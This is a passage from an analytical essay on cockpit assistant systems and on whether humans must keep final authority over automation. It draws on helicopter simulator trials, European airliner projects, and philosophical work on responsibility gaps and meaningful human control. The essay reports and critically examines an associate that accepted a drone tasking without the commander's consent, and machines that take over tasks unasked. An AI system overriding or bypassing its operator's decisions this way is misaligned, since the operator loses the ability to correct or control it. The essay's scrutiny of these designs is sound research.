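A *task model* connects these elements. It is a machine-readable hierarchy of everything the crew might have to do, from mission tasks such as entering the operating area down to elementary tasks such as a single check. For each task, developers store how long it takes, what constrains it, how it relates to other tasks and how demanding it is. For some tasks, they also store different ways to divide the work between the crew and the automation. For example, setting up the aircraft's systems for transit has three options, from manual to automatic.

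The associate infers which tasks a pilot is doing by comparing his gaze, his use of the controls and his speech with the signs that each task should produce. If he is looking outside, moving the stick and talking over the intercom, he is probably flying manually and speaking to the commander. The associate counts a task as part of his activity once the evidence gives it more than 50% support.

Each task also has a *demand vector* of eight numbers, one for each kind of mental resource:

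| | Spatial | Verbal |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Judging distance from the ground | Reading a checklist |
| Hearing | Locating the source of a sound | Listening to the radio |
| Thinking | Picturing a route | Working out what a message means |

The other two numbers cover responses, which are either manual or vocal. To estimate the load of several tasks at once, the associate combines their vectors with a conflict matrix from the psychologist Christopher Wickens's theory of multiple resources. According to this theory, two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same resources. In a simple calculation of this kind, two tasks with demand vectors d and e produce the load

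W = Σₖ(dₖ + eₖ) + Σₖₗ cₖₗ.

The first sum adds up the demands, and the second adds a penalty cₖₗ for each pair of resources k and l, where the first task uses k and the second uses l. The penalty is large when both tasks need the eyes for spatial information and smaller when one needs the eyes and the other the ears. During take-off, a pilot can therefore listen to the radio more easily than he can find his position on a map.

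The same calculation works for future tasks. The associate breaks the plan into elementary tasks, schedules them and estimates the load at each future moment. It predicts a workload peak wherever the estimate exceeds a threshold. In one example, the tasks for entering the operating area overlapped with mission planning, and the associate forecast the peak before the crew reached it.

The forecast can be no more accurate than the stored numbers. Each demand vector is set for a task, so it is the same for a rested pilot and an exhausted one. The fourth element, departures from a pilot's usual behaviour, could help reveal the difference. If the associate overestimates the load, it may relieve a pilot who was coping well.

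### Three triggers and three questions

Three kinds of event can trigger help. The first is a neglected task, which the plan required by now but the crew has not done. The second is a current or predicted workload peak. The third is a critical event that the associate could not have predicted, such as a system failure, a new enemy position or a threat to one of the drones.

The associate traces each trigger to the task or tasks that would resolve it. It then works through up to three questions:

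- Is the crew already working on the problem?
- If not, could they handle it on top of everything else they are doing?
- If they could not, is the risk high or extreme?

The associate answers the second question by adding the missing task to the crew's current activity and calculating the combined load. It then uses the answers to decide how much to do.

| Finding | Level of help | What happens in the cockpit |
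|---|---|---|
| The crew is already on it | None | The associate stays silent |
| The crew has capacity to spare | Guide attention | A message appears and the display highlights the relevant objects |
| The crew lacks capacity | Simplify the task | A button offers the solution in one press, or the automation does a larger share |
| The crew lacks capacity and the risk is high or extreme | Take over the task | The associate performs the task, announces it aloud and adds it to a list on the display |

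In one simulated flight, a pilot mixed up the checklist after take-off and switched on the landing lights over ground where there might have been enemy troops. The associate first drew his attention to the lights. Because he was flying low and had little capacity left for another manual task, it also offered to switch them off if he pressed a button on the control stick. He pressed it, and the lights went off. The associate detected the mistake and prepared the correction, but the pilot decided whether to make it.

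At the last level, the software departs slightly from the 2010 rules. The third rule requires that the human be unable "in principle" to perform the task, while the software requires only that the crew cannot handle it at that moment on top of their other work. For example, one of the tasks the associate took over was a checklist after take-off, which any helicopter pilot can complete. The looser test makes the associate more useful, because trained pilots can do almost everything their job requires, but it also means that the last resort is used considerably more often.

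That checklist came up during a departure from a threatened landing zone. Enemy troops were approaching from the south, and the planned route led south-west before turning sharply north. The helicopter was so heavily loaded that the pilot had to exceed its maximum continuous power to take off. Completing the checklist would activate the electronic warfare system that helps protect the helicopter, but two of the three steps in setting up the aircraft for transit were still undone. The pilot was flying the take-off and locating the helicopter on the map, which both drew heavily on spatial vision and spatial thinking. The associate therefore switched the set-up to its fully automatic version. The pilot later rated the intervention 6 out of 7 for support, timing and fit with the situation, and 5 for clarity.

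### The forgotten reconnaissance

In another case, the commander was responsible for sending drones to scout the helicopter's route before it flew there, but he forgot to assign one to the next leg.

1. The associate found that the reconnaissance task for this leg was missing.
2. The commander was not working on the omission, because he was busy with another drone that was already reconnoitring a different stretch.
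3. The associate estimated the load of doing this and planning the missing task at the same time, and predicted an immediate workload peak. A reminder alone would have given him one more thing to do.
4. It instructed the mission planner, a separate program that helps the commander to plan, to work at a higher level of automation and propose the next relevant tasks.
5. The planner proposed the forgotten reconnaissance.
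6. Because the task was urgent and critical, the associate accepted the proposal without waiting for the commander.

The commander rated the intervention as very helpful and appropriate. The sixth step matters most for his authority because another program accepted the planner's proposal in his place, and the drone received a new task before anyone in the crew had agreed to it. Normally he can accept, reject or ignore the planner's proposals himself.

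Brand and Schulte consider this proper work for a partner, because the associate is there to pursue the work objective without being asked. The helicopter's mission and destination had not changed. The commander's job already included having the route reconnoitred, so the associate was completing his plan to his own standard. Using the drone to look for a more worthwhile mission would have exceeded that role.

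This defence works as long as the commander really forgot. Suppose he had kept the drones away from the valley on purpose, because their noise would warn the enemy that a helicopter was coming. The associate might not be able to tell this deliberate omission from a lapse, and none of the three questions separates the two. Acting on its own understanding of the mission, the associate would then send the drone and undo the commander's decision. He might be able to recall the drone, but perhaps not before the enemy heard it.

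The older CAMA system guarded against this by trying to distinguish a pilot's errors from his intentions. According to Lenz and Onken, CAMA responded to an apparent error with a warning and a proposed correction. If the pilot seemed to have acted on purpose, CAMA changed its own plan to match, so he could alter course without explaining why. Any such classification will sometimes be wrong, but a mistaken proposal does less harm than a mistaken action, and CAMA generally left the action to the crew, who could accept, modify or reject the routes it suggested. A later section discusses whether a machine that acts first is compatible with human authority at all.

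### What the pilots thought of it

Brand and Schulte tested the associate with military helicopter pilots in the institute's mission simulator. Seven pilots, with an average age of 50 and about 3,900 flight hours each, formed four crews, with one pilot serving in two crews in different seats. After about two days of training, the crews spent three days flying transport missions, including medical evacuations and combat rescues, that lasted about 46 minutes on average. The researchers included many sudden threats and changes of goal because experienced pilots make few mistakes under a normal workload, which would have left the associate little to correct. The pilots found the missions very stressful but realistic.

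The associate intervened in 37 different types of task. The researchers went through 45 interventions in detail with the crews, who rated them as follows:

| Pilots' judgement | Share of interventions |
|---|---|
| The type of help suited the situation | 93% |
| The intervention was useful | 87% |
| They felt no time pressure because of it | 87% |
| They felt supported | 84% |
| The timing was appropriate | 78% |
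| They clearly understood the type of help | 78% |
| They had enough time to solve the problem | 67% |
| The associate did not do enough | 14% |
| The associate took away too much work | 11% |

Most of these ratings are high, but the 78 per cent for understanding is the most worrying for human authority. In about ten of the 45 cases, the pilots did not clearly understand what kind of help they were getting, and in at least seven of those they approved of it anyway. Their approval is reassuring about the associate's judgement, but a pilot who is unsure whether the associate has reminded him of a task or done it for him is poorly placed to overrule it.

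The crews also found the associate hard to predict. It did not announce its interventions in advance, and they depended on a workload estimate that the crews could not anticipate. Occasionally a pilot and the associate began the same task at the same time, and the pilot then had to spend time working out what had happened. Jennings's commitments and conventions should prevent this kind of duplicated work, but the software could not rule it out completely because both the pilot and the associate take time to act on a decision. Brand and Schulte suggest announcing the division of tasks beforehand.

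The associate reportedly prevented the total loss of the helicopter several times. In one case it lowered the landing gear just before touchdown. In another it replanned the flight path shortly before a threat was detected. A purely advisory assistant might have been too slow in these cases.

Every crew flew with the associate, so there was no comparison group. Brand and Schulte chose an exploratory design because suitable pilots are scarce and missions this complex are hard to repeat exactly. The design shows when the associate intervened and what the pilots thought of it, but not how many helicopters the crews would have lost without it. A pilot might have noticed the landing gear himself a second later. He might also have checked it sooner without an associate to rely on, in which case the associate would have helped create the danger it then averted. An ordinary warning horn might have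 worked just as well.

The study also does not support Brand and Schulte's claim that assistance without information about the task could not have corrected such errors, because they did not test that kind of assistance. The percentages are less precise than they appear, because the 45 ratings came from only seven people and so are not independent. The missions concentrated on the most stressful parts of the job, so an associate that is welcome there might be a nuisance on a quiet flight.

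The group's earlier evidence has similar limits. At a NATO research symposium in Oslo in April 2000, Lenz and Onken reported simulator trials of CAMA in which ten German air force transport pilots each flew a mission three times. The missions included bad weather, crossing traffic, missile sites and a late change of destination. The pilots judged that CAMA improved flight safety, mission efficiency and their chances of survival. CAMA also flew in a research aircraft in March 2000. Pilots have welcomed two quite different associates, two decades apart, so the favourable ratings are unlikely to be a fluke of one small group. But the safety benefit is the pilots' judgment, and none of these trials measured it against flights without the systems.

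### Asking first or taking over

A United States Army study, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), supplies one of the missing comparisons. It tested 24 Army aviators on a computer task loosely based on cockpit work. They had to simultaneously watch warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a moving target centred and manage fuel. As in the Munich system, software estimated workload from the combination of tasks and brought in automation when the estimate left a target range. The software projected workload only five seconds ahead.

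Each aviator tried four versions. In two, the software suggested automating a task and the aviator switched the automation on. In the other two, the software took over the task by itself. Each method had one version with a display that explained what the automation was doing and why, and one that left most of this out.

When the automation asked first and the aviators controlled the handover, they understood the situation much better across it (η² = 0.58, on a scale from 0 to 1). They also trusted the automation more appropriately and spent less time checking on it. The explanatory display increased their workload and worsened their understanding of the situation. The best overall combination was a sparse display with consent, and the worst was a detailed display with forced takeovers.

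These results are evidence against letting the associate take over tasks routinely, and they support the order of Onken and Schulte's rules, in which takeover comes last. They also complicate the Munich group's plans to make the associate more transparent. More explanation may help pilots who do not understand an intervention, but another panel to read could add to the workload of a pilot who needed help because he was already overloaded. A short spoken announcement may take less of his attention than a panel, though the Army study did not test one.

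The experiment is weaker evidence about emergencies. Its forced takeovers happened whenever the estimated load left the target range, whereas the Munich associate takes over only when the risk is high. Watching lights and balancing fuel tanks is also much simpler than flying a mission, and the aviators had no wider objective that the software could share. Vogl and colleagues acknowledge the argument that forced takeovers can be vital for safety when an operator is incapacitated or slow to respond.

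### Trials with airline pilots

European researchers are now testing similar assistants for airliners, aiming for flights where one pilot is alone at the controls for part or all of the journey. The assistant would have to keep the workload manageable for one person, check the pilot's actions as a second pilot would, and respond if the pilot falls ill. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which funds this research for the European Union, says of one such project, DARWIN, that human pilots will remain "the ultimate decision-makers".

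The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested DARWIN's "teaming display" with 19 commercial pilots in a cockpit simulator in June and July 2025. According to *DLR tests display for task management in the cockpit* (DLR, 2025), the display lists the tasks that need doing and assigns each to the pilot or the assistance systems. It can take the pilot's current performance into account, and the pilot can change the assignments by hand.

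The researchers compared two variants. In the first, the pilot had to agree to each reallocation of tasks and received several options for each decision. In the second, reallocations took effect automatically, and he received a single recommendation that he could accept or reject. In the second variant, he therefore still decided where the flight went, though he had less choice.

Each pilot faced four flight situations, with and without the display, while the researchers recorded his gaze, decisions, workload and situation awareness. Unlike the Munich study, this design could show whether the display helps. So far, DLR has reported only an initial finding that the display can support work in the cockpit. It has not given any figures or said which variant did better.

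DARWIN was also tested in flight. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* (2025) describes four flights by four test pilots in a four-seat aircraft near Gorizia, Italy. When a pilot pretended to be drowsy, the system issued increasingly strong alerts and shifted tasks from the pilot to the machine. When a pilot pretended to be incapacitated, it began an automatic emergency landing. This is the clearest case for the third Munich rule, since an unconscious pilot is in principle unable to do any task. The original destination may also have to give way to the nearest suitable runway, so designers have to decide in advance what the objective becomes when nobody on board can choose it. Four flights can show that the equipment works, but they are too few to show how often it would mistake a resting pilot for an unconscious one.

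DARWIN, like the Munich associate, depends on predicting workload. CORDIS's *Digital Assistants for Reducing Workload & Increasing collaboratioN*, a progress report to the end of 2024, says that the project's monitor can already predict task load along a planned route with high accuracy. It also says that more research is needed on the effects of multitasking, the effects of switching between unrelated tasks, and the exact timing of tasks during a flight. An associate most needs to get these right when the pilot is busiest, because that is when several tasks coincide.

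In JARVIS, a second European project, Collins Aerospace and Boeing are developing an assistant called AIR-DA. It follows the pilot's radio exchanges with air traffic control and helps the pilot carry out instructions during taxiing and take-off. Later in the flight, it supports the pilot's decisions and helps with preparing for landing. *DLR evaluates new digital assistant for the cockpit* (DLR, 2025) describes a trial with 21 commercial pilots in September and October 2025. Each pilot flew three situations with and without the assistant. The researchers also wanted to know how much information about the AI pilots need to trust it. They were still evaluating the data at the time of the announcement, which gave no results.

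In a smaller trial, reported in DLR's *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit* (2025), eleven of fourteen pilots said that an assistant that weighs factors such as runway length and distance from the airport helped them decide more quickly. Speed is useful in an emergency, but a quick decision may also mean that the pilot accepted the machine's answer without examining it. The SafeTeam project ran another smaller trial, which looked at what pilots did as well as what they thought. It gave airline pilots in a simulator an assistant for monitoring the approach to landing and found a safety benefit, especially in whether pilots followed the rules for breaking off a landing and climbing away. The airline's procedures already specify when a pilot should do this, so the assistant helped pilots follow a standard that people had set before the flight.

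## The arguments for leaving the last word to the human

Schulte, Donath and Lange reserved the work objective for the human in 2016, citing only "ethical and other reasons". In 2009, Schulte, Meitinger and Onken had given one ethical and one practical reason for refusing to build a machine that sets its own objective. Aviation has long relied on a different argument, that whoever is responsible for a flight must have authority over it.

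### A machine might choose a harmful objective

The ethical argument takes up one sentence of the 2009 paper. Spelled out, it runs:

1. A machine that can assign itself a work objective could choose one with unforeseeable or harmful consequences for people.
2. Engineers should refuse to build machines that could do this.
3. Engineers should therefore refuse to build machines that can assign themselves a work objective.

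People choose harmful objectives too, so the argument works only if machines are worse in some respect. Its defenders could say that machines are harder to predict and correct. A commander's colleagues have a fair idea of what people want, and they can argue with him or refuse to help. A software fault could appear on the same day in every aircraft that runs the program. This worry applies more to a language model than to an early Munich agent, whose possible goals developers can inspect in advance.

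The call to refuse such machines outright can also be challenged, because almost any useful machine could hurt someone, and engineers normally weigh that risk against the benefits. Here the balance often favours refusal, because a crew usually receives its objective before take-off, when a person has time to decide, and little is lost by keeping the machine out of the decision. That reasoning fails when the pilot is unconscious and nobody else on board can choose where to land.

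A more serious difficulty is that a machine can do harm while pursuing the objective people gave it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that adjusts its walking style as it learns. It starts galloping because this saves battery power, and runs into a small child. Engineers who must refuse every machine that could choose a harmful action would have to refuse the associate system too, since it proposes routes and sends out drones. If they may accept such risks in return for the help, they need a further reason to treat objectives differently.

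A reasonable argument for leaving the objective to the human is that people judge everything else the machine does by it. A commander who knows that a flight is meant to reach a hospital can recognise a bad route, but he would struggle to tell whether a machine that had picked its own destination was going wrong. Control of the objective is therefore especially valuable, though the robot dog example shows that it is not enough to prevent harm.

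### A machine that nobody commands

The practical argument is that a machine outside human authority would be useless:

1. People build machines to serve human work in its broadest sense.
2. A machine that is not subject to human authority does not serve human work.
3. People therefore have no use for such a machine.

A robot pet does no obvious work, and its owner may enjoy it because it acts independently. The claim still holds if amusement counts as work "in its broadest sense", but it then has almost no content.

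People can also benefit from a machine without commanding it. For example, a robot that obeyed no one could still serve them by clearing litter from beaches unasked. The Munich engineers could reply that nobody could rely on such a robot, because nobody could stop it if it started clearing away birds' nests. I think most people would find this reply persuasive, but it supports a power to stop or redirect the machine, which is less than a power to set its objective.

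Even if the argument succeeds, it requires only that *some* human be in command. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, points out that an automated car serves several people's goals at once. The traveller picks the destination, while designers and lawmakers set the car's goals for safety and traffic rules. In the helicopter example, headquarters could send the objective straight to the associate, which would tell the commander his mission. The associate would still serve human work under human authority. This arrangement puts an agent above a human, so the Munich scheme excludes it, but the practical argument gives no reason to do so.

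Responsibility looks like a more promising basis than knowledge for giving the commander permanent authority, because he will have to answer for the flight however well informed the automated associate is. Superior knowledge is unreliable as a basis because it depends on the comparison. The commander can see that a seventh patient is waiting when headquarters cannot, but an associate connected to three drones may see more than he does.

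### Whoever answers must have authority

Charles Billings, whose principles of teamwork the Munich group borrowed, gave this argument its best-known form in aviation. In *Human-centered aircraft automation* (Billings, 1991), he looked for ways to make automation a better tool for pilots "without compromising human authority". He reasoned that the pilot must be in command because the pilot bears ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight. Being in command requires being involved, and being involved requires being informed. The Munich group could require that every member of a team be involved and informed, but not that every member be in command, because two members cannot both have final authority.

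Billings applied the same reasoning to air traffic controllers, as Dekker, in *Human-centred automation for ATM*, recalls from a conversation with him. The argument was roughly this:

1. People will ultimately hold the human operator responsible for what happens.
2. It is wrong to hold someone responsible for something over which he lacks full authority.
3. The operator must therefore have full authority over what happens.

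The claim that the operator will be held responsible describes a practice that varies. In February 2016 one of Google's automated cars hit a bus, and the company accepted some of the responsibility. That May, a man died when his Tesla collided with a truck while in autopilot mode. Tesla said, in a statement Nyholm quotes, that the customer is "always in control and responsible". If manufacturers always answered for accidents, the same argument would give them the authority. The argument shows that authority and responsibility belong together, but not who should have them. The operator's presence and ability to act could be a reason to choose him, but automation may weaken that reason by reducing his ability to act.

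The demand for *full* authority is too strong. Nyholm notes that a person who knowingly uses a dangerous device that works at random is responsible for the harm it does, even though he cannot predict or control it. Military commanders are likewise responsible for what their soldiers do, even though they do not direct every move. If partial control can be enough to make someone responsible, the helicopter's commander may need authority over the objective and the most dangerous decisions, but not over every turn a drone makes.

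### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued that with some machines nobody has even this much control. On his account, a person is responsible for an action only if he knows the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. For ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who is responsible, because it specifies how the device will behave and so passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

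Learning machines disturb this division. Matthias describes a vehicle on Mars that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. One day it falls into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle based its decision on experience gathered after landing. Nobody had enough control over the decision to be responsible for it, which Matthias calls the *responsibility gap*. He thought the gap was widest for neural networks, because designers cannot read what the networks have learned, and for machines that learn by trial and error while in use, because mistakes are part of that method. Engineers can at least inspect and correct programs with explicit rules.

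Requiring a human to approve each decision would, in principle, close the responsibility gap. Matthias rejects this for software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, because nobody would need the software if an expert were always there to check it. The same objection applies to an associate system that has to ask an overloaded pilot before every step.

Nyholm replies that the responsibility gap is much smaller than it looks, because today's machines do not act independently. They pursue goals that people set, and people supervise them and can stop or modify them. He compares this to a bank robbery in which an adult gets a child to help. The child may do most of the work, but the adult is responsible because he started the robbery and directs it. With a military robot, commanders set the goals and engineers update the software, so the difficult question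 is which of these people is most responsible. Nyholm suggests asking who can start or stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who broadly understands how it works. He also considers ownership and professional roles relevant.

This reply gives the Munich rule some unexpected support. On Nyholm's view, people remain responsible for a machine largely because it works towards their goals under their supervision, so a machine that chose its own goals would weaken the grounds for holding them responsible. He accepts that real gaps in responsibility could open if people lost control of their machines altogether. But the bank robbery comparison favours his case, because the adult wants the bank robbed, whereas nobody wanted the Mars vehicle to end up in a hole. The operator and programmer may be responsible for deciding to send a learning machine to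 Mars without being responsible for that particular mistake. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be at fault for selling a learning machine without proper warnings. The two philosophers are therefore partly discussing different things, Nyholm the decision to use the machine and Matthias what it then did.

### Meaningful human control

International debates about autonomous weapons produced the principle that people must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Governments adopted the phrase before anyone had defined it precisely. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control.

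The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It covers what the system would do in other circumstances as well as what it does now. One image classifier told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but it relied on snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was not tracking the difference between the animals. Similarly, a drone that harms no civilians only because none are nearby is not tracking its commander's wish to spare them.

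The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand both what it can do and that others may justly blame them for its effects. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that nobody is then in meaningful control, although everyone has good intentions.

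Neither condition requires the operator to have the last word at the moment of action. The reasons a system tracks can belong to designers, legislators or commanders far away. Conversely, an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on has the last word but no meaningful control. Meeting both conditions also does not guarantee a good outcome. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both, which makes his guilt clear.

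In the helicopter example, tracking protects more than the work objective. If the associate sends a drone into a valley the commander was deliberately avoiding, it leaves the objective unchanged but fails to respond to a reason that mattered. Deciding whose reasons count is difficult, though, because headquarters may want the valley searched. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can disagree about which reasons are relevant, and that an automated car should follow the traffic rules rather than its driver's own interpretation of them. Designers therefore cannot use the theory to decide who has authority, because they have to settle that before they can test for tracking.

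### The moral crumple zone

Billings reasoned that the operator must have authority because he will answer for the outcome. An employer or manufacturer can also reverse this argument and hold the operator responsible because he had authority, even if that authority existed mainly on paper.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator is blamed for the failure of a system over which they had limited control. The term comes from the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash. Unlike that part, which protects the driver, a *moral crumple zone* protects the technology's reputation while harming the operator.

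One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot stopped working and the aircraft switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. One of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At extreme angles the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped, so the warning started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

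The official investigation described a combination of causes, but many American headlines focused on the pilots. Elish traces this partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the human can be said to have failed. The pilots were also relatively inexperienced at flying by hand, because the automation normally flew the plane.

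In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reached a very different conclusion, finding Air France and Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter and "solely and entirely responsible" for the deaths. According to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*, the court held that they could have prevented the accident by dealing sooner with known risks, including icing of the tubes and inadequate pilot training. A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023 because, as Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports, it found imprudence but no indisputable causal link to the crash. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation.

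The judgment shows that operators do not always get the blame, but it hardly refutes Elish. She was writing about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, and expected crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, but the court ruled almost seventeen years later. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the accidents became widely known, months of inquiry had traced them to the software.

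Saying that the human has final authority over an associate system can lead people to blame the human before anyone has looked at what happened. In the Munich trials, pilots sometimes did not understand what the associate had just done. A pilot in that position can hardly exercise his authority, but he would still be the obvious person to blame.

### Matching authority to ability

Frank Flemisch and colleagues proposed a way to detect such mismatches in 2012. They distinguish four things that people often lump together as "control". *Ability* is having the skill and resources, including time, to perceive a situation, choose an action and carry it out. *Authority* is what someone is allowed to do. *Control* is actually influencing events. *Responsibility* is the duty people assign beforehand and the blame or credit they assign afterwards. They also separate the authority to control something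 from the authority to change who controls it.

Their main rule is that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. If R, A and B stand for the share of a task for which someone has responsibility, authority and ability, then

R ≤ A ≤ B.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second when an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead. If its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. A driver who takes one second to react covers 20 metres before braking, so he needs 45 metres in all. An automatic system that reacts in a tenth of a second needs 27 metres. The driver therefore cannot avoid the obstacle by braking, even with full authority over the car. If the law also made him fully responsible for the collision, his responsibility, authority and ability would be R = 1, A = 1 and B = 0.

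Flemisch and colleagues faced a similar case in HAVEit, a European project on highly automated vehicles. Their system could take over and brake in an emergency, but the driver could still override it even though he could no longer handle the situation. They knowingly accepted this inconsistency because the law at the time required that drivers always be able to override the automation.

Designers can remove such a mismatch by giving the driver more time, taking away his authority to interfere, or making somebody else responsible for emergency braking. The rule does not determine which is best. The quantities are also hard to measure. Flemisch and colleagues admit that people seldom express responsibility as a precise share in advance, though courts may do so afterwards. Still, applying the rule makes designers consider each decision separately. A driver who cannot brake in time can still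 decide where to go, so he can keep authority over the destination without having it over the brakes.

### Could the machine share the responsibility?

Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic, Gianfranco Basti and Tobias Holstein have proposed sharing responsibility among developers, companies, regulators, users and the AI systems themselves. In their design, one AI learns from people how to behave well, and another checks the first one's behaviour before it acts. According to Mälardalen University's *Should AI and Humans Share Responsibility?*, the AI systems would be responsible for tasks such as monitoring and evaluating risks, but would not be morally or legally responsible.

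That restriction makes the proposal easier to accept but less helpful for solving Matthias's problem. Calling an associate "responsible" for watching the fuel means that watching it is the associate's job. If the associate fails, somebody must still explain the failure, compensate the victims and perhaps face punishment. Using the same word for doing a job and for being accountable when it goes wrong could make it easier for a company to blame its software.

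Making machines morally responsible would be a much bolder step. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected that holding a machine responsible makes no sense because it cannot suffer from punishment. Nyholm added in 2017 that an automated car cannot discuss the reasons for its actions, or defend or change them in response to criticism. Language models have weakened Nyholm's objection, since they can give reasons and revise their answers when challenged, although it is disputed whether they understand the criticism as a responsible person would. Sparrow's objection still stands, because a fine or a prison sentence gives people a reason to be careful, and it is hard to see what would do the same for a copy of a program. The French judgment suggests an alternative, which is for a court to hold an organisation responsible when no single person controlled the outcome.

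### Authority over the objective or over every action

The arguments reserve different decisions for people, and often for different people.

| Reason | What it reserves | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| A machine might choose a harmful objective | The objective and, by the same logic, any action that could do serious harm | Any suitable human |
| A machine should serve human work | The objective, or at least the power to stop and redirect the machine | Whoever the machine works for |
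| Whoever answers must have authority | Everything that person will answer for, possibly every action | The person who will answer |
| People need meaningful control | No fixed set of decisions, but the machine must respond to human reasons throughout | Designers, commanders, lawmakers or users |
| Authority should match ability | Only decisions the human is able to make | Whoever is able to make them |

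Only the practical argument fits a rule limited to the objective, and it offers no particular reason to give the pilot that authority. The argument from responsibility does offer one, but in Billings's version the argument is for giving him authority over the whole operation of the aircraft, as United States aviation rules do. Designers who limit the pilot's authority to the objective cannot then hold him responsible for everything else. If an associate lowers the landing gear at the wrong moment and the pilot had no chance to stop it, the people who built, approved or deployed the associate should answer for the damage.

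## When the machine acts without or against the human

People sometimes have full authority over a machine but no time to use it, or they use it wrongly because they have misread the situation. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) therefore argues that whether the human must have final authority over automation depends on the context.

Inagaki and Sheridan discuss *trading of authority*, the passing of control over a task between human and machine, which either can start. A pilot who switches on the autopilot starts the trade and stays in command. When a car brakes because its driver has not, the machine starts the trade, and the driver is briefly not in command. Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge that machine-initiated trading violates Billings's principles of human-centred automation, but they think safety may require it.

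A machine could have reason to step in if the human has not done something the situation requires, or has started something the situation rules out. Inagaki and Sheridan analyse a driving example of each. They write that it would be almost obvious that the computer should act if it were always right about the road and the driver, so they assume that it can be wrong about both.

### A driver who does not brake

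When the car ahead of a distracted driver slows sharply, his car's computer first checks the traffic for danger. If it detects any, it checks whether he is braking. If he is not, it can either sound a warning or brake for him.

A warning prevents the accident only if three things happen. The computer must detect the danger (probability d), it must recognise that the driver is not braking (n), and the driver must respond in time (w). Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the computer's two checks fail independently, so the probabilities multiply:

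P(warning prevents the accident) = d × n × w.

Automatic braking does not depend on the driver's response:

P(braking prevents the accident) = d × n.

For illustration, let d = 0.99, n = 0.98 and w = 0.8. Automatic braking then prevents 0.99 × 0.98 = 97% of accidents. A warning prevents 0.97 × 0.8 = 78%, because some drivers do not respond to it.

Braking never does worse than a warning on this measure, because w cannot exceed 1. This partly follows from the model's assumption that automatic braking always prevents the collision, whereas a real car may already be too close to stop.

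The computer can also step in when it should not. Let m be the chance that it fails to detect a driver's braking, and f the chance that it falsely detects danger.

| Actual situation | Probability of a mistaken intervention | If the system warns | If the system brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger, and the driver is already braking | d × m | A confusing demand to do what he is doing | The car brakes a little harder than he expected |
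| No danger, and the driver is not braking | f × n | An annoying warning that may cost the system his trust | The car behind may run into him |

Inagaki and Sheridan expect unnecessary braking to be rare, because a car can easily detect whether its driver is pressing the pedal. Wrong braking on a safe road is the serious problem.

### What false alarms cost when danger is rare

Suppose the false alarm rate f is 1%. The chance of wrong braking in a safe situation is then 0.01 × 0.98, or about 1%, which looks small beside the 97% of accidents prevented. But safe situations are far more common than dangerous ones. Suppose, again for illustration, that there is danger in one of every 10,000 situations in which the computer checks a driver who is not braking. A million checks would turn out as follows:

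| | Warning | Automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations | 100 | 100 |
| Accidents prevented | 78 | 97 |
| Interventions on a safe road | about 9,800 | about 9,800 |

The car would brake for no reason about 100 times for every accident it prevented. Automatic braking would prevent 19 more accidents than a warning but cause 9,800 needless stops. If more than about one in 500 of those stops caused a rear-end collision, automatic braking would be worse than a warning. This comparison assumes that all collisions are equally bad and that false warnings are harmless.

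More generally, let p be the share of situations that are dangerous and r the chance that a wrong braking causes a collision. Automatic braking is better than a warning when

p × d × (1 − w) > (1 − p) × f × r.

The case for automatic action is strong when people often fail to respond to warnings, and weak when danger is rare or the machine is often mistaken. Inagaki and Sheridan calculate their probabilities separately for safe and dangerous situations, so their comparison does not show how often each kind of mistake would occur on the road.

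Designers can reduce false alarms by letting the computer collect more information before it acts. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that waiting hurts a warning system because it leaves the driver less time to react. If waiting cut the false alarm rate to one in 100,000, the car in the example would brake wrongly only about ten times in a million checks. Automatic braking would then be better than a warning even if the car caused a collision every time it braked wrongly.

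### A driver who changes lane

In the other example, a driver is about to move into a lane where a faster car is approaching from behind. The computer first looks for signs that he intends to change lane, such as frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks whether the lane is clear. If it is not, the computer has three options:

- It can warn him.
- It can apply *soft protection*, which makes the steering wheel stiffer but lets him override it by pushing harder.
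- It can apply *hard protection*, which ignores his steering for a while, so he cannot override it.

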